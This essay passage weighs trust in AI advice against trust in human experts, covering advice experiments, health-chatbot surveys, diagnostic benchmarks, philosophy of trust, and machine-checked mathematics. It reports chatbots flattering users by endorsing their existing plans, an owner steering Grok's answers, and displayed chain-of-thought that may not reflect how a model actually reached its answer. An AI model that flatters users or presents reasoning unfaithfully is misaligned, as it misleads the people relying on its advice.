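People can now talk to an AI adviser instead of receiving a single number from it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was ChatGPT or a person. Participants rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and also more rational and more convincing. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain these differences.

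One reason may be that ChatGPT mostly agreed with people, which can earn an adviser their trust without changing their decisions. It affirmed what they were planning in 87 per cent of the conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers put the same decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all twenty times. But in the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for the human advisers.

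The human advisers were also strangers with no special knowledge of charities, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a human. So the experiment shows that people trust a chatbot more than a stranger with little to say, but not how a chatbot would compare with a professional.

Other experiments found instead that people trusted human advisers more than AI. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet AI advice about everyday moral dilemmas changed their minds just as much. In a pilot described in Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions*, people trusted identical cybersecurity advice less if they thought it came from AI.

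Two opposing effects could reconcile these results. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that psychologists have found both in studies of emotional support. People rate AI's writing more highly than humans' writing, but they rate any given text lower when they think AI wrote it. If an experiment uses the same text under both labels, only the second effect remains, and people prefer the text labelled as human. If each adviser writes their own answer, the AI's longer and more attentive answers can outweigh the penalty for the label. The second kind of experiment is closer to the choice ordinary users face, because they get the AI's own words.

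Neither kind of trust rating predicted behaviour well. In one experiment by Landes and colleagues, people talked to a real chatbot, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they judged it affected how much it persuaded them. Giving good reasons made it no more persuasive than giving none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately. If so, people are neglecting track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence.

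Many people act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and about 75 per cent of this group said two or three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said so. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the overall share from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, which suggests a machine can meet some of the demand for a personal approach.

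But 59.5 per cent of a control group, who had only chatted about their hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So the 75 per cent partly reflects how readily people say they took a suggestion. The advice also brought no lasting improvement in well-being over chatting about hobbies.

People given investment advice by an AI followed it only partly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Koreans with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The participants then saw either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation from a 2024 AI model and could revise their choices. Of the 81 per cent who made changes, nearly all moved towards the recommendation, usually by about half the distance. The gap between the two groups' final choices was about 37 per cent of the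 gap between the two recommendations. For example, if the aggressive advice put 80 per cent of the money in risky products and the cautious advice 20 per cent, the two groups would finish about 22 percentage points apart.

Choi and colleagues note that people also tend to move only partway towards advice from another person. Neither their experiment nor Luettgau and colleagues' included a human adviser, so both show that people will defer to AI, but not that they prefer it to human advice.

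### Mistakes and distrust

When people see a human expert make a mistake, they may trust the expert less without trusting the machine more. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic adviser. The adviser sometimes missed an invalid course, and in some versions an AI assistant caught the error. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it.

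People apparently held the adviser responsible for the advice, even when software had corrected it. This reverses the usual argument that having someone to blame makes a human more attractive. The AI in this experiment never made a mistake, so the result doesn't show whether people forgive humans more easily than machines.

Some researchers think that distrust of people drives trust in AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations and asked whom they would consult. Students chose an adult 35 per cent of the time and an AI such as ChatGPT 28 per cent. Those who trusted adults, peers and priests less were more likely to choose the AI.

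The question's design partly explains the link. Students could choose only an adult, a peer, a priest, a chatbot or a voice assistant such as Alexa, so a student who distrusted people had little choice but to pick a machine. In real life, that student could also consult nobody. The course-planning experiment is better evidence on cause and effect, because the researchers created the mistake that lowered trust in the adviser, and the AI gained no advantage from it. But one corrected timetable is a much milder experience than years of feeling ignored by doctors. The Reuters Institute found that people in countries with little trust in the news are especially likely to use chatbots to check sources, which is consistent with a real effect but can't establish one.

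People's preference also seems to depend on the kind of question. In *A race to belief* (2025), Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas asked 102 students to choose between an AI and a person. The students leaned towards the AI on factual questions and towards the person on social ones.

### How many people ask a chatbot

Health surveys best show how many people ask a chatbot questions they would normally take to a professional. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34 per cent use chatbots for at least one health purpose, and 25 per cent use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. TechTarget reports that in polls by the health research group KFF, the share using AI for health information rose from 17 to 29 per cent in two years.

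About 8 in 10 US adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, compared with about 3 in 10 from AI, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). West Health (2026) reports that more than half of those who use AI for health do so to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor.

However, a doctor can keep a patient and still lose some authority to interpret medical findings. In the June survey, 22 per cent of adults said they use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20 per cent said they use them to understand laboratory results. These people may accept the doctor's findings but ask a machine to explain them.

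There is less evidence about other kinds of advice. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20 per cent of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of UK adults have asked a chatbot about something personal, most often their health, money or career, and that 18 per cent have acted on its advice without a second opinion. The survey by Uswitch, a commercial price-comparison site, doesn't show how many of these people would otherwise have paid a professional.

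### Why preferences and choices come apart

In most experiments, the human and the chatbot are both free and immediately available. Outside the laboratory, people who want advice at two in the morning can often get it only from a chatbot. In the June survey, 28 per cent of adults cited speed as a reason for using chatbots for health, making it the most common reason, and 22 per cent cited low cost.

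Upper-income Americans are more likely than lower-income Americans to use chatbots for health (48 per cent against 28 per cent), so most of this use can't come simply from people who are unable to afford a doctor. But KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that about one in five of those who use AI for health gave cost or difficulty in getting care as a major reason, and that this was more common among young and lower-income people. Some poorer patients may therefore have to use a chatbot instead of a doctor, when wealthier patients could use both.

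Embarrassment can make people prefer a machine to a person. In the June survey, 18 per cent of adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Worries about privacy can have the opposite effect, since 26 per cent of those who use chatbots for health are not comfortable giving them personal health information. Someone may tell a chatbot about a sexual problem to avoid being judged, and still worry about what the company will do with the transcript.

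Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed a chatbot's advice about as often when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming as when little depended on it. But the researchers had brought them to the chatbot, so the study does not show whether they would have taken serious questions to a professional first. Chatbots also affect who sees a professional, because 15 per cent of US adults use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

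### When the same words are worth more from a person

Emotional support offers the clearest evidence that people prefer humans even when the quality is the same. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine studies in which more than 6,000 people read AI-written replies and found them more supportive and caring if they thought a human had written them. Harvard D3 adds that whether a reply was labeled human or AI mattered when it expressed shared feeling or a wish to help, but hardly mattered when it mainly showed that the writer understood the situation. It also reports that people were willing to wait a substantial time for a human response.

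It is reasonable to prefer empathy from a person. Being understood is useful whether it comes from a person or a machine, but people who want somebody to care about them don't get that from a machine that only produces the right words. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) tested what people choose when they know the source. In one study, participants imagined distressing events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the last of the four studies, participants used experiences from their own lives.

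Participants preferred the human deck but rated the AI's replies higher. They rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who liked AI supplied more of its ratings, but experiments that assigned the replies have also found that people rate AI's higher. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), however, found that people judging replies to somebody else's troubles preferred AI's replies even when they knew which ones were AI's. Perhaps this is because they did not need anyone to care about them.

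The wish for human care is a weak basis for a return to human experts. Patients could keep going to a doctor for reassurance but ask a chatbot about the drug, which is close to Imas's example of a doctor who only delivers the machine's diagnosis. The wish is also not overwhelming. According to *The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, participants in the four studies chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, so they chose the machine's sympathy about two times in five, even though a person's was free and immediately available.

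## Can an AI hold the authority an expert holds?

A patient who wants sympathy from a doctor but asks a chatbot about a drug is treating the chatbot as an epistemic authority. If authority comes from being right more often than the alternatives, an AI can earn it the same way a doctor does. Step 5 of the argument, that the chosen humans deserve the trust, would then fail wherever a machine has a better record than they do.

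### How often is the machine right?

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a program that uses language models to diagnose patients. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the program correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the program scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

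Many earlier tests gave a model a complete summary of the patient and a list of possible answers. In this one, the doctor or the program had to work out the diagnosis step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes how the test was built from 304 cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or program starts with a few lines about the patient. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the rest of the file and reveals a finding only on request. Each medical test has a price, so ordering all of them is expensive.

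MAI-DxO imitates a panel of clinicians who discuss the case, decide what to ask or test next and revise their theories after each result. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, Lapid (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's investigations cost less than the doctors'.

The size of the gap depends on which doctors the program is compared with. *'Better than a Doctor'* (Park, 2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without reference materials got only 22 per cent of the hard cases right, so textbooks and the internet helped them considerably. It also repeats TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, not to generalists working alone. This weakens any claim that the program beats the best human experts, but it matters less to a patient who can see only a generalist during a months-long wait for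 a specialist.

The hard cases also differ from a doctor's ordinary work because nearly every patient in them had something unusual. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 have a rare disease, and a system finds 8 of them but wrongly suspects the disease in 2 per cent of everyone else. It would raise about 200 false alarms, a fault that a test made up of rare diseases could not reveal. The emergency cases partly address this problem, but they came from a database of admissions and may leave out many people whom a doctor would rightly send home.

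Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, told Lapid that older tests were unrealistic because no patient had ever come to him "with a nice summary". But few patients behave like the gatekeeper, which answers exactly what the doctor asks. Real patients forget when the pain started or lie about how much they drink, and somebody has to examine them. Nobody received treatment in the simulation, so it did not establish whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. The Microsoft researchers next plan to test the program on emergency department triage at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

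Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School have tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. Real records are messier than published cases, but a doctor or nurse had already chosen what to record.

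Other results are less favorable to the models. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models usually named the right final diagnosis but were worse at listing the possible ones. Doctors need that list early on, for example to rule out a heart attack in a patient with chest pain. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, surveyed recent trials and concluded that models can match or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that most of the studies used simulated cases and did not show that the models were safe or effective in real care.

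Forecasting contests produce a cleaner track record, because nobody knows the answers when the entrants give their forecasts and anyone can check the forecasts later. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

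Winning one contest takes some luck, so a direct comparison between teams is more informative. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Metaculus has usually scored such comparisons with a logarithmic formula:

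lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability ÷ bots' probability)

Both probabilities are those the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. A lead of 20 points is like giving that outcome a 61 per cent chance when the bots give it 50 per cent. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1 per cent.

A good forecast still leaves much to interpret. A traveller who learns that a border has a 30 per cent chance of closing may not know what would cause it to close, or whether that risk justifies cancelling the trip.

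### When should an AI's word replace one's own reasons?

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange starts from records like these to argue for machine authority. He argues that an authority does not have to be an expert, but only has to be in a much better position than the person asking. Some philosophers also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to explain its judgements. Lange rejects this requirement, partly because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities without meeting it. That reasoning is rather hasty, since people may be wrong to treat AI as an authority. But a reliable source does give people good reason to believe what it reports, even if it has no beliefs of its own.

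Zagzebski argues for preemption, the idea that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons. If some AI systems are authorities, her argument applies to them too. Lange thinks it looks even stronger for AI, which doesn't get tired and can improve much faster than a person. But he argues that the standard objections to preemption are also stronger for AI. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. They may get most of their information from the same system, and so never find a reason to doubt it. And a doctor who gives up their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no reasons left to work with.

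Lange therefore proposes that people defer to a proven system by default, but hesitate in four situations. Suppose an AI reads a patient's chest X-ray and reports a tumour. The patient should hesitate if they are a child and testers validated the system only on adults, or if the system has often misread images from this kind of scanner. The patient should also hesitate if a comparably reliable radiologist disagrees, or if an old operation left a scar that the system probably did not take into account.

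Lange calls this a "total evidence" view, on which a person adds the AI's word to their other reasons instead of replacing them with it. In practice it is closer to preemption than the name suggests, because a patient who is in none of the four situations simply defers to the AI. The main difference is that the patient has to keep checking for those situations.

Watching for disagreement is worthwhile even when the human is less accurate than the machine. Suppose an AI reads 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly, a radiologist reads 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 X-rays, and the AI will be right on 18 of those, so a patient who had to choose between them should follow the AI. But because the radiologist makes different mistakes, the disagreements also show where a further test would be most useful. If that test were always right, using it on those 26 patients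 would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 98.

But novices can rarely tell whether they are in one of Lange's four situations. Most people don't know what a system's validated domain is, and a general chatbot that answers questions about tumours, tenancy law and tax may not have one. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities. The closest are specialised tools, such as programs for reading medical images that have been through rigorous clinical trials and let doctors question odd results. His case for machine authority is therefore strongest for these tools, which patients seldom consult directly, and weaker for the chatbots they do consult.

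### Can anyone trust a machine?

A more basic objection is that accuracy justifies relying on a machine but not trusting it. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Someone who trusts another person can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Immanuel Kant, for example, took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier noted that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

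Katherine Hawley explained the difference between trust and reliance in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). To trust somebody to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to keep it. Kant had made no commitment to the neighbours who set their clocks by his walks, so they relied on him without trusting him in this sense. On Hawley's account, people stop relying on a broken clock but don't distrust it, because it had no commitment to tell them the right time.

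In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argued for a related view, that a speaker who tells somebody something offers an assurance that it is true, and that a listener who treats the words only as evidence misses this assurance. A thermometer reading is evidence that a child has a fever. A doctor who tells the parents that the fever is harmless also provides evidence, but takes responsibility for the claim being true as well. On this view, an AI's diagnosis is more like the thermometer reading, however accurate it is.

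An AI may still be an epistemic authority, but this shows that a human expert can offer something extra. Patients can question their doctor, complain to the licensing body and sue for negligence. These powers encourage doctors to take care even when nobody will measure the result.

Companies can take on some of this responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a company took responsibility for its system's diagnoses, patients could trust the company and rely on the system, much as passengers trust an airline and rely on its engines. But chatbot companies commonly tell users to check important answers, which is close to declining to vouch for those answers.

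A machine's record can also be better evidence than a person's. Suppose others check 50 of a doctor's diagnoses of some condition and find that 40 were right. With so few cases, the doctor's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent. Testers can run a model on 5,000 cases before any patient relies on it, and if it gets 80 per cent right, the plausible range is only 79 to 81. But that result applies to one version of the model on one kind of case, and a company can replace the model overnight, while few doctors change that quickly.

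Much of what people call trust in human experts may also be mere reliance. Most patients never meet the pathologist who examines their biopsy, and they rely on the pathologist as they rely on the microscope, without thinking about motives. Hawley could reply that the pathologist has a professional commitment whether or not anyone thinks about it. A patient who learned that the pathologist had signed the report without looking at the slide would rightly feel betrayed. But that commitment comes from a job and its rules, and a law or contract could impose a similar one on the company that supplies a program.

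A contract can't make the program itself care about the patient. This hardly matters when the question is whether a biopsy is cancerous and testers have established how often the program is right. It matters more when a patient asks whether another round of chemotherapy is worth the misery. Nobody can look up the right answer afterwards, so no such record is possible, and the patient depends heavily on the adviser's good will. Human experts have their best claim to interpretive authority on questions like this one, although a rushed or indifferent doctor has a much weaker claim.

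### Shared mistakes, flattery and steering

Two doctors who trained in different places will often make different mistakes, but two copies of one model may make the same ones. Suppose the second opinion on the 100 X-rays came from another copy of the same AI and repeated the first copy's answers. There would be no disagreements to investigate, and ten patients would have a wrong diagnosis backed by two apparently separate opinions. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that this could happen across whole societies if most people rely on systems that learned from overlapping data and pursue similar objectives.

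They also describe how AI systems could mislead each other. One system, preparing a report on market sentiment, might pick up a fictional story about a company's collapse from social media and report it as news. Other systems would then repeat the report, and investors might see what looked like several independent sources. Few investors could trace the reports back to one story.

Doctors share errors too, particularly those they learned from the same textbooks. A company can correct a fault in a widely used model for everybody at once, which a textbook publisher can't do. But somebody has to notice the fault first, most likely someone who can reach a view without consulting the model.

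Flattery could make a system less reliable for its users than it was in tests. Maier and colleagues found that ChatGPT endorsed what people already planned to do far more often than human advisers did. A test case describes symptoms neutrally, but a frightened user may write that theirs must be indigestion. If the system tends to agree, its score on neutral cases will overstate its accuracy for the people who most want a particular answer. Marchal and colleagues point out that users may find a system unhelpful or pedantic when it keeps raising other points of view, so companies have little reason to eliminate flattery completely.

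AI software works without social or economic pressures, which Lange counts in favour of AI authorities, but its owner may have advertisers to please, shares to sell or political aims. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once because the change was so clumsy, but they would be much less likely to notice if a chatbot recommended one painkiller slightly more often than another.

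Money influences human experts too, as Goldman's example of drug companies funding cancer research suggests. But a company that wants to sway a whole profession has to win over thousands of people, some of whom will refuse or tell a journalist. Whoever controls a popular model can change the advice it gives millions of people in an afternoon, with only a few employees knowing.

### Does displayed reasoning show understanding?

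Many AI systems write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Writing these steps lets the model do more computation and tends to improve its answers. The steps also look like an expert thinking aloud. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary of these steps, or a label such as "analysing".

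Lack and colleagues argue that this display makes it easier for people to defer for bad reasons. A phrase like "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" makes the system seem like a thinker, and therefore like something people could consult. But people do not defer to every thinker; they would not ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. Users defer when they also believe that the thinker is superior, and they already tend to regard computers as precise and objective.

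The paper reports no experiment of its own and does not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. Its evidence comes mostly from research on other kinds of explanation. In one study, clinicians saw AI advice with explanations that contradicted medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, people trusted answers more when they came with explanatory material, even though the material was random. In an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. This suggests that explanations protect novices least, although novices most need help judging the machine.

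The impression of understanding can also lead people to trust a system with tasks that nobody has tested it on. A person who is good at spotting pneumonia on a chest scan has usually learned a lot of other medicine too. A program may have learned only to spot pneumonia, and may fail with a rarer disease or a different group of patients. Lack and colleagues call this mistake the fallacy of composition, because it treats competence in one part of medicine as competence in the whole.

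They recommend that developers and teachers discourage people from asking models for their reasons. This seems too strong when the user can check the reasons. If a chatbot says to avoid grapefruit because of a tablet the user takes, the user can read the leaflet in the box, which is just as informative even if the chatbot's explanation doesn't reflect how it produced the advice. Human experts can also reach a conclusion by instinct and find the reasons afterwards.

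Lack and colleagues are more persuasive when they draw on the philosopher Alex John London, who compares medical AI to drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials show that patients get better. Similarly, trials that measure patient outcomes would be a better reason to defer to an AI than any explanation it produced. The simulated tests of diagnosis have not yet provided that evidence.

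### Making AI systems answerable

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, accept that AI systems will take on many of the roles that scientists, journalists and teachers now have. They ask what would justify trusting these systems. They think human experts are credible partly because of the institutions around them, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and that AI systems would need similar institutions.

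Under one proposal, developers should show that a system is competent in each field before they release it widely for use there. The system should separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why experts disagree about a question, and keep up with the news. For example, a system that learns of a new pope should also update what it reports about the Catholic Church's views.

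Marchal and colleagues also want systems to make claims that others can prove wrong. A system should be able to list the evidence and tools it used, show how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and state what would change its conclusion. This demands more than displaying a chain of thought, and they admit that it will require considerable progress in understanding how models work. They add that long explanations can backfire, since some users ignore them and others become overconfident simply because there is an explanation. Finally, a system should admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when better evidence appears, as an honest expert would.

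Several of the proposals concern identity and records. An AI system would carry a cryptographic credential stating its owner, model version and main training data. Signed records would trace each claim back through every system that handled it. If two trustworthy systems gave conflicting answers, a third could examine their records and decide between them.

A credential of this kind is like an entry in a medical register, where patients can learn who a doctor is but not whether today's diagnosis is right. It would help with steering and silent updates, because users could at least find out that the model had changed. It would help less with shared mistakes, because the third system might have learned from the same data as the other two. Catalini and colleagues warned against having AI check AI for this reason. Detailed records of who asked what would also make surveillance easier, as Marchal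 and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper argues that people outside the AI companies should decide how much error is acceptable before a system may act alone in fields such as medicine or law, and that major updates and retractions should be publicly recorded. These measures would supply some of the accountability that Baier, Hawley and Moran found in relations between people. However, the paper does not test the plan or estimate its cost, and a company that profits from releasing systems quickly has a reason to resist it.

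AI could also help people understand and assess the human experts they consult. Marchal and colleagues imagine an assistant that translates a lawyer's jargon, looks for conflicts of interest and suggests questions to ask. A client could then apply several of Goldman's tests without knowing any law. But the client would have to trust the assistant's judgement of the lawyer, and a biased assistant could turn people against honest experts as easily as expose bad ones.

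Even in this plan, AI systems depend on people. Marchal and colleagues call for "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that human experts have checked and that AI systems can use as a reference. Libraries, universities and museums would maintain them, and governments and private funders would support the academics, librarians, editors and journalists who do the checking. These people would greatly influence what everyone else believed, but a reader who got an answer from an AI might never learn their names.

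## Who explains the discoveries that machines make?

Marchal and colleagues want human experts to check the material that AI systems rely on, but in mathematics a computer can do much of the checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. About 45 per cent came with code that lets a program check at least part of the argument. The company later withdrew three of the papers that had no code because of a sign error. If a program can confirm a machine's result, people don't need a human expert to vouch for it, though they may still need one to explain what it means.

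### What a proof checker guarantees

Most of this checking uses Lean, a program introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics and the steps before it. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that the kernel is the only part users have to trust. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor, someone without credentials or a language model.

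However, the theorem in the code may not be the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code uses natural numbers instead, which looks right, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

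People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept an argument that Fermat found in the seventeenth century, and a careless reader might think Lean had checked the whole theorem. The documentation for Comparator, a Lean tool for checking solutions to set problems, describes a cruder trick. Someone asked to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer, then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself.

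According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the paper's main result does not appear in the code. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the manuscripts also claim infinitely many.

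Even an expert may struggle to tell whether the statement is right. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the code states the right theorem, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof worked, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

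Anyone can run Lean in principle, but some proofs are now too large for an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked the same writer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a more powerful one. Nobody had done these tests for many of OpenAI's manuscripts by November, although nothing prevented it. The first step of the argument, that there is more information than people can attend to, therefore applies to experts too.

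There is also pressure to produce checked mathematics faster than people can look at it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but worry about calls to put the whole subject into code as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Checked but not understood

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow once checked a proof by hand in roughly the way Lean does. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he recalls that his doctoral supervisor, Michael Sipser, gave him a difficult handwritten proof in 1985. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. Sipser then stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote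 a different proof of it.

The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

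Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the area. He blamed this partly on his papers, which gave experts the results without much of the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time sharing his thinking, and many more people were able to join in. A company that posts hundreds of hard-to-read proofs at once might also drive mathematicians out of a field.

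The Jacobian conjecture shows how different checking a result can be from understanding it. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first.

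On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's Claude Fable model. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes the post in its title. A social media post would usually be a poor reason to give up an old conjecture, but anyone could check this counterexample by working out the determinant and confirming that two different inputs gave the same output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with Isabelle, another proof checker, in an entry dated the same day.

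The next day Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. Tao noted that the counterexample can be verified very quickly but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. He also restated the conjecture in simpler terms. The condition on the determinant is equivalent to being able to undo the map near any given point, so the question was whether such a map can also be undone as a whole.

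A spiral ramp in a car park gives a rough picture of how the Jacobian conjecture could be false. Each small patch of the ramp corresponds to its own patch of the floor plan, but a car's position on the plan doesn't show which level it is on. This picture illustrates what failed but doesn't explain why the particular counterexample works. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that account for the combinations of variables in the counterexample, but not for the numbers that multiply them. A program confirmed the counterexample within a day, and people were still trying to make sense of it afterwards.

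### What a proof changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis needed even more interpretation. It is about 3-SAT, a puzzle of setting n yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names three settings, at least one of which must hold. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying all 2ⁿ combinations, but the work still grew like 2^(cn) for some positive number c. If c were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the work. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could avoid this kind of growth. Many results about which other problems are hard assumed their hypothesis.

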